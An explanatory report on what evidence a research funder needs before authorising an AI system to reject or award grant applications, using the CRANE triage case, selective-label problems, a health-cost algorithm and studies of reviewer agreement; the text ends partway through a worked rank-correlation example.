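# Evidence needed before an AI system makes final decisions in grant review and similar selection

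## What is being authorised when a model decides

Research funders award much of their money by competition. Researchers submit proposals, other researchers assess them, and a panel recommends which to fund. In the last few years funders have started to try AI systems on parts of this work. Many of these are large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can read a proposal and produce a score or a written review. Often the system only advises the people who decide. A *final automated decision*, by contrast, is an outcome for an applicant that takes effect without a person having judged that case. Someone at the funder must choose whether to authorise such decisions, and may have little more to go on than a claim that the model agrees with past decisions 90 or 95 per cent of the time. Employers, hospitals and schools face versions of the same choice.

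### The CRANE call

In its latest funding call, the Cyber Security Research and Networking Environment (CRANE), a British network led by Oxford University's computer science department, used an AI tool to reject half of the proposals before any person had read them. CRANE has £6 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, according to ITPro's *New research network launched to bolster UK's cybersecurity*. Times Higher Education reported the rejections on 25 September in *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Academics protested, and by 5 October CRANE had promised to review all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

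*Triage* normally means an early step for selecting which applications go on to full review, but for the half that went no further, it was the final decision.

The dates suggest that this was CRANE's Phase One Pilot Projects Call. CRANE (2026) published the call document on 15 June, offering about £580,000 in total and up to £50,000 per project, and told applicants to expect an outcome by 11 September. One of its suggested research topics was how people can keep meaningful control when they work alongside AI. CRANE also wrote that "We may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals". Under the same clause, reviewers were accountable for their reviews and the award panel decided the final ranking.

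An applicant could fairly have taken this clause to mean that a person would read every proposal. But no reviewer is responsible for a proposal that drops out at initial assessment, and the panel never ranks it. The clause neither permits rejection by AI nor rules it out. It is quite possible that CRANE authorised a sorting tool, which then made final decisions without anyone having explicitly authorised them.

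CRANE has published very little about the tool. The call document and the call's web page, CRANE's *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*, do not name the tool, give a pass mark or describe any test on earlier proposals. They also leave unclear whether half the proposals fell short of a fixed standard or CRANE set the standard to eliminate half of them. The result of the second review is also unknown. In early December 2026, the network's funding page, CRANE's *Calls and Funding*, listed the call as closed and gave no outcome. CRANE promised to keep a record of its decision-making until March 2030, so someone could still work out how many good proposals the tool rejected. Until someone does, the case is evidence only of how easily a funder can slide into final automated decisions, not of whether AI can pick out weak proposals.

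### How a grant competition runs

Proposals leave a competition at several points and for different reasons. Staff first check eligibility and remit. These checks are mostly factual, covering whether the applicant works at an eligible organisation, whether the form arrived on time and whether the topic belongs to the scheme. Reviewers then score the remaining proposals on merit. In UKRI's interdisciplinary scheme, according to its published flow chart (UKRI, 2023), each outline proposal goes to three members of a standing college of reviewers. The college chairs look again at any proposal with divergent scores. UKRI then sifts the proposals by score, with some balancing to keep the portfolio diverse, and the chairs agree on at most 300 outlines to go forward to full proposals. Applicants rejected at the outline stage get general feedback rather than individual comments.

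Full proposals usually go to a meeting. At ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a programme director and at least three other experts, two of them from outside the agency, assess each proposal. They then meet, and the director weighs their scores in making the final recommendation. CRANE planned a more typical panel, which would rank the proposals by quality, mark those it considered unfundable and look at the spread of topics.

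The funder then draws the budget line by going down the ranking until the money runs out. CRANE's £580,000 would have covered eleven projects at the full £50,000, or more if some were smaller.

A panel can reject an application because it thinks the project is not worth funding, or because the money ran out on higher-ranked projects, even though it liked this one. Funders' records often show both as rejections. A model trained on such records learns a mixture of the panel's judgement and the size of that year's budget.

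### Why funders want to automate

Funders are short of time to read applications. James Wilsdon, director of the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), and Geraint Rees of University College London gathered application counts from 12 funders around the world. The counts rose by 57 per cent between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and late 2025, according to RoRI's *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding*. The increase varied widely, and RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* gives 14 per cent for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships and 142 per cent for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

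Wilsdon thinks generative AI probably accounts for a significant portion of the increase in applications. That seems right, but AI can't be the only cause. UKRI's applications rose by more than 80 per cent over seven years, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*, and that period began well before ChatGPT was released. In *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, Salmon (2026) points to tighter finances, which leave researchers in some areas with fewer calls to apply to and more pressure to win those that remain.

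The rise in applications to the European Research Council (ERC) has mixed causes. Its Starting Grant call that closed in October 2026 received 7,710 applications, 60 per cent more than a year earlier, but the ERC had also widened eligibility from researchers two to seven years past their doctorate to anyone within ten years of it. The planned budget fell to enough for about 373 grants. If that budget stands, roughly one applicant in twenty will succeed, according to ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*.

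The reason for the growth in applications matters to anyone considering automatic rejection. An early cut loses little if the extra applications are mostly thin, machine-written ones, but it removes work that deserved a reading if they come from good researchers competing for fewer calls. The evidence on the cause is poor. Mari Moora, who has sat on an ERC panel and is now the University of Tartu's vice-rector for research, told ERR News that average quality had not risen with the numbers, and that she had reviewed many more proposals that AI might have written. But she suspected AI because the text was dull and unoriginal, and people write text like that too.

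Refusing to automate has drawbacks too. In Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*, Wilsdon and Rees predict that funders will end up making "largely arbitrary choices" and urge them to use AI tools in review themselves. UKRI also aims to cut processing times by at least half by 2031. Yet seven of the eight measures it announced in September 2026, in *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI*, do not rely on AI to assess anything. In one, UKRI staff will sort applications and may reject some at the desk. Another is distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. A pilot of that method cut the time from deadline to decision by 53 to 65 per cent, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*.

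An authoriser should therefore ask for evidence that automatic rejection does better than a desk check by staff or a round of distributed review, since an overloaded panel is much easier to beat. UKRI plans to begin with a trial of AI on past applications, and its chief executive has promised to keep "expert human judgement at the heart of every decision".

### Targets, labels and errors

The *target* is what a selection is meant to find, here research worth funding. Nobody can observe it on the day of the decision, so developers train and test their models against a *label*, a recorded answer such as a past panel's verdict.

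A model that copied review panels perfectly would match the label every time but could still miss the target. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine a researcher who wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a small language, with no existing dataset or agreed measure of success. A rival proposes to study an English-language system and already has data and early results. A panel can reasonably call the rival's project more feasible, but if panels keep choosing on that basis, the small language stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before.

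Suppose, though, that somebody did know the truth about each application. Every case would then fall into one of four cells.

| | The system lets it through | The system rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Fundable application** | correct advance (a) | false rejection (b) |
| **Application that is not fundable** | false acceptance (c) | correct rejection (d) |

A *false rejection* is a fundable application that the system rejects, and a *false acceptance* is an unfundable one that it advances or funds. Three common measures combine the cells in different ways:

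- *Recall* is the share of fundable applications that the system lets through: a / (a + b).
- *Precision* is the share of applications let through that are fundable: a / (a + c).
- *Headline accuracy* is the share of all test cases in which the system's output matches the recorded answer: (a + d) / (a + b + c + d).

Most systems produce a score, and the funder picks a *threshold*, the score below which the system rejects an application. Raising the threshold rejects more applications, both bad and good, so recall falls or stays the same while precision usually rises. Each threshold gives the same model a different balance of recall and precision, so a developer who quotes a single pair of figures has already chosen a threshold for the funder. That choice is a policy decision, because it depends on how many good proposals the funder is prepared to lose to save a given amount of reading.

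Headline accuracy hides this choice because it counts false rejections and false acceptances equally. It also depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of applications that are truly fundable. If one application in ten were fundable, a system that rejected everything would be 90 per cent accurate. Funders sometimes receive 5, 25 or even more than 100 proposals for every award, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, but these ratios do not give the base rate directly because there are fewer awards than fundable proposals.

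At CRANE, half of all applications fell in the right-hand column, as rejections. Separating the false rejections from the correct ones requires reading those applications. The second review should make that possible, at least if the reviewers' opinions are treated as correct, and CRANE would help other funders by publishing the counts.

### Five grants of authority

A model has whatever authority someone gives it, and whoever gives it that authority remains responsible. Two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body of the Trump administration, used ChatGPT to pick out humanities grants for cancellation. One gave it hundreds of grant descriptions and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), without defining the term. The government argued in court that ChatGPT, and not its officials, had decided which grants to cut. In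 May 2026, a US federal judge rejected this argument and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", according to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*.

A team at the Open University has £106,078 from UKRI to test language models in four grant-review roles: as a filter for low-quality proposals, as a third reviewer, as a "meta-reviewer" that combines other people's opinions, and as a scorer of single criteria such as originality (Open University, *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant*). For the person who signs the authorisation, the name of the role matters less than what happens to an application after the model scores it. On that basis, there are five things one could authorise.

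The mildest role a model can be given is **advice to reviewers**. The main evidence needed here is whether panels decide better with the advice than without it, rather than the model's own accuracy. Even a very accurate model can make a panel's decisions worse if reviewers rely on it in the cases where it errs. This role is already contentious. The EU Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in February 2026 after a Polish company complained that outside experts' use of AI systems had made the evaluation of its bid unfair, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Ombudsman probes risks of AI use in funding proposals evaluation*.

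With **automatic advance**, the model sends strong applications to the next stage and people read all the others. A mistake mostly wastes reviewers' time, since a later stage can catch a false acceptance, and the relevant measure is precision. But if the next stage has a fixed number of places, as with UKRI's cap of 300 outlines, each application the model advances by mistake may take a place from one that people would have chosen.

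Under **automatic rejection with a human check**, the model marks applications for rejection and a person confirms or reverses each one. *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook on AI for research funders, includes a case study of the "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain, which screens applications in roughly this way. The evidence has to cover the model and the checker together by showing how many fundable applications the model marks for rejection and how many of those the checker rescues. If the checker has half a minute per file and never reverses anything, the model is in effect making the final decision to reject.

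Removing the checker leaves **automatic rejection without a human check**, as at CRANE. Because reviewers then see only the applications that got through, a funder could run such a system for years and notice every false acceptance but never a false rejection. The evidence therefore has to come from a separate exercise in which people read rejected applications in full. Recall is the most important measure, but an average isn't enough, because the losses might fall mostly on one field or one kind of applicant. The funder also needs to know whether recall stays high once applicants start writing for the model, and whether the law permits the arrangement.

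Last, a funder could authorise **automatic award** and pay out on the model's ranking. It would then need evidence that the model ranks the top of the list well, because a tool that separates hopeless proposals from the rest may be no use for ordering the best few per cent, where the funding cutoff falls. False acceptances now cost money, and applicants have much more to gain from gaming the score. Because the budget is fixed, awarding all of it also means rejecting everyone else, so the funder would need the evidence for automatic rejection too.

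Good performance in one of these roles does not show that a system is ready for the next, because the same score can be acceptable in one and unacceptable in another. Suppose a model advances ten applications, all of them excellent, and leaves fifty equally good ones behind. Its precision is 100 per cent. That is a good result if people go on to read the rest, but if the rest are rejected, fifty excellent applications are lost.

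### Why a high score leaves the question open

A recent study by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard offers strong evidence for AI reviewing. They took 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to comment on drafts before journal submission, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus write a review to match each one. Three former journal editors then compared ten randomly chosen pairs. They preferred the AI review 87 per cent of the time, and a second AI model acting as judge preferred it every time, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. The study has not yet been peer reviewed, and the 87 per cent appears to be based on just 30 judgements, 26 of which favoured the AI. However, the human reviewers were paid for their work, and King had expected to find a justification for keeping them.

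This is decent evidence for letting AI advise reviewers, but it has almost no bearing on whether AI may reject anyone. rapidPeer does not turn papers down, and the editors compared the quality of the reviews without having to choose which papers to turn down. A reviewer can write excellent comments and still set the pass mark too high or too low. King himself asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic should "be deciding what's good science", and he and Worthington worry that AI reviews could make science more conventional.

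A test of agreement with past decisions comes closer to the job, since it at least involves accepting and rejecting, but it measures only how well the system matches those decisions. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*, Rees fears a system in which agents write the applications and other agents review them, and which ends up measuring "how well agents simulate what funders have previously rewarded". Such a system could score extremely well against past decisions. The funder also could not tell from a score of 95 per cent on old files which applications made up the other 5 per cent, or whether anybody would have caught the mistakes.

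The difficulty often starts before the AI has scored anything. When the Estonian Research Council told universities in 2026 that it planned to test AI on funding applications, Moora replied for the University of Tartu that the council's letter did not make clear "what specific task AI would perform", according to ERR News' *Prorector*. She said the council also had not explained how the AI would relate to the existing expert review or what criteria it would use to judge the experiment. Without those details, nobody can say which errors matter or what error rate would be tolerable. A funder's own staff can likewise ask any developer at what stage the model acts and who, if anyone, reads what it rejects.

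## Check that the score measures what the selection is for

When a developer reports 95 per cent agreement, the figure is hard to interpret unless the funder knows what the model's output was compared with. Grant records contain three possibilities: the panel's decision to fund or reject, the experts' scores, and what the funded projects produced. A model can match one of these well and another badly, and any of them can fail to reflect which research was worth funding.

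### Decisions, scores and results

Past decisions are the easiest label to collect, because a funder has one for every application, including those it rejected. High agreement with them would show that the model can reproduce what panels did with similar applications, but not that the panels chose well. That is still useful to a funder whose only complaint about its panels is that they are slow. Past decisions also depend on each year's budget. For automatic rejection, a panel's list of proposals it considered unfundable, which CRANE planned to draw up, would be a much better label than the list of all unfunded proposals.

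Expert scores avoid the budget problem. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) used them to test six language models on 2,267 applications to two British research councils. They measured agreement by *rank correlation*, which runs from -1 to 1 and shows how closely two scorers agree on the order of the same cases. Their best model reached 0.26 against the average of the outside reviewers' scores but only 0.17 against the average of the panel members' scores. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because panel members scored only the applications that had got past the reviewers, and saw the reviewers' scores first. An automatic rejection system would mostly deal with the kind of proposals that dropped out on low reviewer scores, and those have no panel score.

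High agreement with expert scores would show that a model can stand in for expert opinion, but not that expert opinion is right. Thelwall and colleagues argue that no gold standard exists to settle that question. In a field with competing schools of thought, a score may depend on which school the reviewer belongs to. Reviewers also tend to be harsher on topics they know well, so a proposal that no specialist reads has an advantage. Old scores also carry the prejudices of their time. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, tested models against Swedish panel scores from 1994. Women then had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores, so closer agreement with those scores would be a doubtful sign of a better model.

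Later results, such as publications, citations and patents, seem closest to what the selection is for. High agreement between these results and the model's scores would show that, among funded projects, the model gave higher scores to those that produced more of what the developer counted. It would be little evidence of how well the model scores unfunded projects. These results also take years to collect, since ten-year citation counts exist only for research funded at least ten years ago.

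### Whether panel scores predict results

The gap between label and target would matter much less if panels could reliably tell which projects would succeed. The best-known dispute over whether panels can do this involves two analyses of the same American data.

In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published a study of more than 130,000 research project grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. NIH panels give each application a percentile score, and lower scores are better. Li and Agha counted the publications, citations and patents that followed from each grant, and compared grants from the same panel and year, adjusting for the applicant's publication record, career stage and institution. A score about ten points worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer publications, 19 per cent fewer high-impact publications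 and 14 per cent fewer patents.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that many of these grants had scores too poor to be funded today. NIH seldom funds anything beyond the 20th percentile, and some of its institutes stop near the 10th. So they reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better. Within this group, the score accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in productivity.

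They also calculated the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a grant picked at random from the more-cited half has a better score than one picked at random from the less-cited half. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and the panels' scores gave 0.54. If NIH had funded only half of these grants, choosing them by score, a grant from the more-cited half would have had a 58 per cent chance of being funded. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 334 produced no citations.

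The two analyses conflict less than it seems. Even in the narrower sample, each extra percentile point went with about 9.6 fewer citations, so ten points would mean roughly 96 fewer, a large average difference when the median grant had about 128. But citation counts vary so much between grants that the score is almost useless for predicting any one grant's count. A funder choosing thousands of grants would probably get more citations by following the scores, but a panel that prefers a proposal at the 12th percentile to one at the 15th is close to guessing which will be cited more.

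Other studies, from before and after 2016, mostly support Fang and colleagues' findings. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Haining Wang, 2026) reviews several of them. At one NIH institute, the scores of 6,873 grants predicted which ones led to a top-decile paper with an AUC of only 0.52. At a funder of biological sciences, scores correlated moderately with later citations, but the sample was only 227 funded projects. A systematic review of 105 studies concluded that grant review is at best a weak predictor of later performance.

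All of this matters mainly for automatic awards, where the funder needs the top of the list to be in the right order. Automatic rejection depends on whether scores identify seriously flawed applications. Fang and colleagues report general agreement that reviewers can tell these from sound ones. This is plausible, but project results can't confirm it because hardly any low-scoring projects were funded.

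The little evidence from below the funding line is mixed. The American stimulus package of 2009 briefly gave one NIH institute extra money, and the institute funded 165 grants that its usual cutoff would have excluded. According to Haining Wang, the citation impact per million dollars of these grants was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 grants above the line. This does not prove that the two groups were equally good, and the extra grants came from the better-scored applications below the cutoff.

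Wang's own study looked further down the ranking, but at papers instead of grants. It followed 10,625 papers that a leading computer science conference had rejected. Choosing a fixed number of them by average reviewer score gave more later citations, over a two-year window, than drawing the same number by lottery, so the scores contained some information about the rejected work. However, a rejected paper can still be published elsewhere, whereas a rejected project often never happens. Wang could also verify later citations for only 69.8 per cent of the eligible papers.

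### What citations and patents leave out

These studies treat citations and patents as the target, but they are imperfect labels too. Fang and colleagues point out that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while the funding cutoff got stricter, so newer grants tend to have both better scores and more citations regardless of what the reviewers knew. Comparing grants within a year, as Li and Agha did, should remove most of this effect. When NIH makes an exception for a low-scoring application, it also tends to fund it late in the financial year and often cuts its budget, which could reduce its output for reasons unrelated to the idea.

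Citation rates also differ between fields, and famous researchers attract citations partly because they are famous. Most NIH grants never lead directly to a patent, and those that do can take many years. A model trained on such labels might learn to give higher scores to well-known people in fields that publish and patent heavily. It would also learn to give lower scores to projects that were worth funding but failed. Thelwall and colleagues give the example of a promising vaccine abandoned because of unexpected side effects. Funding that project may have been the right decision given what was known at the time.

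The decision also changes the outcome, and we can observe only the outcome of the decision that was made. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a framework for thinking about proxy labels, calls this an intervention effect. A grant pays for the staff and equipment that produce the papers, and it may even lead to the next grant. Trattner and LaRosa describe a 2018 study of early-career researchers in the Netherlands with nearly identical review scores who fell just above or below a funding threshold. Over the next eight years, those just above it received more than twice as much further funding as those just below, and the study did not find that achievements from the first grant explained the difference. A model that predicted future funding could therefore score well by picking out past winners, which could be mistaken for an ability to identify talent.

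### An algorithm that predicted cost when the aim was need

The clearest case of a model that passed its tests against the wrong label comes from health care. American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial software to choose those patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores that one widely used product gave to 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their doctor for consideration.

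The programme was meant for the sickest patients. The developer had trained the software to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year, which seems reasonable, since sick people cost more. The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059.

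The score was a poor measure of illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The health system spent about $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost made Black patients look healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer programme by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

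To find out how much the label mattered, they trained three new models in the same way on the same hospital's data, each to predict a different outcome. They looked at the patients each model placed in its top 3 per cent.

| Label the model learned | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
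| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last, even though all three models look reasonable on the two middle columns. Doctors corrected the original software's selections only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same scores.

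The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The new label cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training method.

A grant funder could make the same mistake by training a model on past awards when it wants original research. The hospital had diagnoses and blood tests to check against, but funders have no comparable test for a good proposal. The closest substitute is probably to have fresh readers, who don't know the original outcomes, rate a sample of old applications on how important the work would be if it succeeded and, separately, on how ready the team was to start. These ratings could show that the model's ranking follows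 readiness and ignores importance, which a comparison with past decisions could not show.

### Selective labels

Labels are *selective* when people learn the outcome only for the cases they accepted. A court finds out whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if the judge grants bail, and a funder finds out what a project produces only if somebody pays for it.

Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals and funds 20. Some years later, 12 of the 20 have produced good work and 8 haven't. A developer runs a model on all 100 proposals, and it accepts 40 and rejects 60. Among the 20 with known results, it accepts 11 of the 12 good ones and rejects 7 of the 8 poor ones. The developer reports 90 per cent accuracy (18 of 20 correct) and 92 per cent recall (11 of 12 good proposals accepted).

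But the other 80 proposals have no results. The model let 28 of these through and rejected 52, and nobody knows how many would have produced good work. Here are two possibilities:

| | Funded (results known) | Unfunded, if few rejections were mistakes | Unfunded, if many were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, and the model lets it through | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Good, and the model rejects it | 1 | 2 | 20 |
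| Poor, and the model lets it through | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Poor, and the model rejects it | 7 | 50 | 32 |

If few rejections were mistakes, the model has missed 3 of 24 good proposals, a true recall of 88 per cent. If many were, it has missed 21 of 42, a true recall of 50 per cent. The developer's report would be the same in both cases. Without any information about the 80, true recall could be anywhere from 17 to 97.5 per cent.

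One tempting way around this is to count every unfunded proposal as a failure. In the example, this gives a recall of 92 per cent however many unfunded proposals would have succeeded, because none of them can count as a loss. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) identifies this assumption as one of two ways human bias passes into a model. The other is training the model on the human decision itself.

Another correction is to give more weight to funded proposals that resemble unfunded ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections of this sort often fail. If panels have never funded a certain kind of proposal, there are no similar funded proposals to give more weight to. Panels may also have known things that the files leave out, such as how an applicant did at interview. In that case, an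 analyst may be able to give only a range for the model's performance, according to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026).

Better remedies exist, though each is partial. The most direct is to fund a few rejected proposals at random and see how they turn out. Funders that already use lotteries near the cutoff, as the Health Research Council of New Zealand does in one scheme, get some of this information with little extra effort. But it covers only proposals near the cutoff, and a model that rejects half of all applicants makes most of its rejections far below it.

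Funding randomly chosen low-ranked applications would be expensive. If a funder paid for ten such projects and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that upper limit to 5 per cent would take about 60 projects with no successes. At CRANE's maximum of £50,000 each, they would cost £3 million, around five times the budget of the whole call. Having people read a random sample of the rejected applications in full would cost much less, but it would give the funder expert opinions rather than project results.

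A funder can compare lenient and strict panels without extra spending. Suppose it assigns 100 similar proposals at random to each of two panels, and the lenient panel funds 30 while the strict one funds 20. The analyst takes the lenient panel's 30 projects, whose results are known, and has the model drop ten. If the remaining 20 do better than the strict panel's 20, the model has chosen better than the strict panel would have. Researchers call this *contraction*, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how an earlier study of bail used it to show that algorithms could outperform some judges.

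Grant panels rarely allow such clean comparisons, because funders assign proposals to them by subject. The method also provides no evidence about proposals that even the lenient panel rejects. Some researchers fill that gap by assuming that a case is bad if every decision-maker would reject it. This seems unwise for grants, since every panel might reject a proposal for being unfamiliar.

Finally, a funder can follow up the applicants it rejected. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) cites evidence that the best rejected proposals score as high on average as accepted ones on publication measures. Follow-up costs little, and every funder that automates should do it. It works best for projects that found money elsewhere. For unfunded projects, it measures the applicant more than the proposal, and it probably understates what the applicant could have done, because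 the Dutch applicants who narrowly lost were also less likely to apply again.

### The case against predicting outcomes at all

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that people should presume predictive optimization illegitimate until the developer shows otherwise. The term means using machine learning to predict a future outcome for individuals and then making decisions about them based on the prediction. A funder that distrusts past decisions and instead trains a model on later results to select applicants would be doing this. The researchers collected 47 possible examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages. They studied eight in detail, including software for bail, hiring, lending and child protection, as well as the health product that predicted cost.

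Developers usually promise that these systems are accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues accept those aims and argue that the systems fail to meet them, for seven reasons:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The developer can rarely measure the thing that matters.
- The training data differ from the cases the system will meet.
- Social outcomes are hard for anyone to predict.
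- Errors fall unequally on different groups.
- A proper appeals process uses up the time that automation saved.
- People change their behaviour to suit the system.

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight cases. Some of the support for their claim about accuracy is striking. The health technology company Epic advertised an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool, but a later independent study measured 0.63. The full pattern is less certain, because many of the 56 entries in their table rest on partial or circumstantial evidence. They blame developers' secrecy, which is fair, but those entries remain unproven.

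How much of this applies to grants depends on what the model is trained to predict. A model that learns from past panel decisions falls outside their definition, because it doesn't predict a future outcome. They call that *automating judgment*, and say it inherits every limitation of human judgment except inconsistency. A model that predicts which projects will be highly cited is much closer to their definition. They also ask for less justification when a system hands out opportunities than when it imposes burdens such as detention, and for more when a public body is deciding and people have few alternatives. Research grants are opportunities, but the funder is often a public body and applicants may have few alternatives.

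Human selection has the same faults. Panels cannot observe the target either, they learn the results only of the work they funded, and applicants have always written to please them. Wang and colleagues describe human judgement as noisy, costly, biased and often vague about its goals. If human decisions are noisy enough, even a model trained on flawed data might improve on them, and the bail study suggests that this can happen.

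This reply is right about panels, and it shows that a model need not be perfect. But only a direct comparison can show that a particular model is better than a particular panel. The reply also overlooks that different panels make different mistakes, so a good proposal that fails at one funder may succeed at the next. If several funders adopt the same model, a good proposal that it rejects will fail at all of them. The burden of proof therefore seems to fall on whoever wants to automate, at least for final decisions.

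Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries as an alternative, in which funders draw at random from all applicants who meet a minimum standard. This makes sense near the top of the ranking, where the NIH scores predict so little. But somebody still has to apply the minimum standard, and that is the job funders most want to use AI for.

### Questions to ask about the label

The person authorising the system can ask the questions below without understanding how the model works. If any of the answers on the right apply, the funder should not authorise the system to reject or award automatically, but it could still use the model to advise reviewers while collecting better labels.

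| Question for the developer | Answer that should stop the authorisation |
|---|---|
| Who gave the recorded answers, and what were they judging? | Nobody knows, or "rejected" covers both weak proposals and good ones that the money didn't reach. |
| Which applications had a recorded answer? | Only those that got funding, but the recall figure claims to cover all applicants. |
| What did you do with applications whose results nobody knows? | "We counted them as failures." |
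| Did you test the model against a second label, closer to the aim of the call? | No, or the two labels lead to very different rejections and nobody can say which label is better. |
| In which part of the ranking did you test it? | Among strong applications near the funding line, when the model will be cutting the bottom half. |
| If you used later results, how did you allow for field, age and the effect of the grant itself? | "We used total citations." |
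| When the model and the panel disagreed, who was right? | "The panel, by definition." |

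## Compare the model with human reviewers and with simpler methods

A funder can't judge how well a model agrees with reviewers until it knows how well reviewers agree with each other. For example, a model whose scores correlate with reviewers' scores at only 0.25 may predict them about as well as one reviewer's scores predict another's. Most funders could measure agreement between reviewers from their own records, because they already collect several scores for each application.

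### How far reviewers agree

The best-known result comes from *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), in which Pier, Brauer and colleagues re-created the NIH's review process. Forty-three reviewers scored 25 real applications and agreed no more than chance would produce. Pier and colleagues concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

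Discussion increases agreement among reviewers on the same panel, but not between panels. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels and -0.05 between them. A funder that requires a model to match the agreement within one panel is therefore setting a standard that a second human panel would not meet.

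However, all 25 of Pier and colleagues' applications had eventually won funding, and people find it harder to agree on how to rank things that are all good. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee studied 72 biomedical applications, each scored by three reviewers. They calculated the *reliability* of a single review, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications. It was 0.37 across all 72, but low or even zero when they looked only at the top few. So the NIH experiment is decent evidence that reviewers can't rank strong applications, but weak evidence about whether they can recognise bad ones. A developer therefore shouldn't cite it to excuse a model that will reject the bottom half.

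*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of ordinary applications, covering 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder, and the average of all an application's reviews had a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications, and very little came from some reviewers being habitually harsh or generous.

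Reviewers agree more in some programmes than in others. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among the experts who reviewed applications for an EU fellowship scheme. A funder therefore has to measure agreement among its own reviewers, on the same applications that it uses to test the model.

### What a rank correlation shows

Here is a made-up example with five proposals and two models. Reviewers score from 1 to 6.

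| Proposal | Reviewers' average | Reviewers' rank | Model X's score | Model X's rank | Model Y's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5.5 | 1 | 5.3 | 2 | 3 |
| Q | 5.0 | 2 | 5.4 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 4.0 | 3 | 5.1 | 3 | 5 |
| S | 3.0 | 4 | 4.9 | 5 | 2 |
| T | 2.0 | 5 | 5.0 | 4 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation is based on the sum of the squared differences between each proposal's two ranks. With *n* proposals and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)). The sum is 4 for Model X, which gives a correlation of 0.8, and 14 for Model Y, which gives 0.3.

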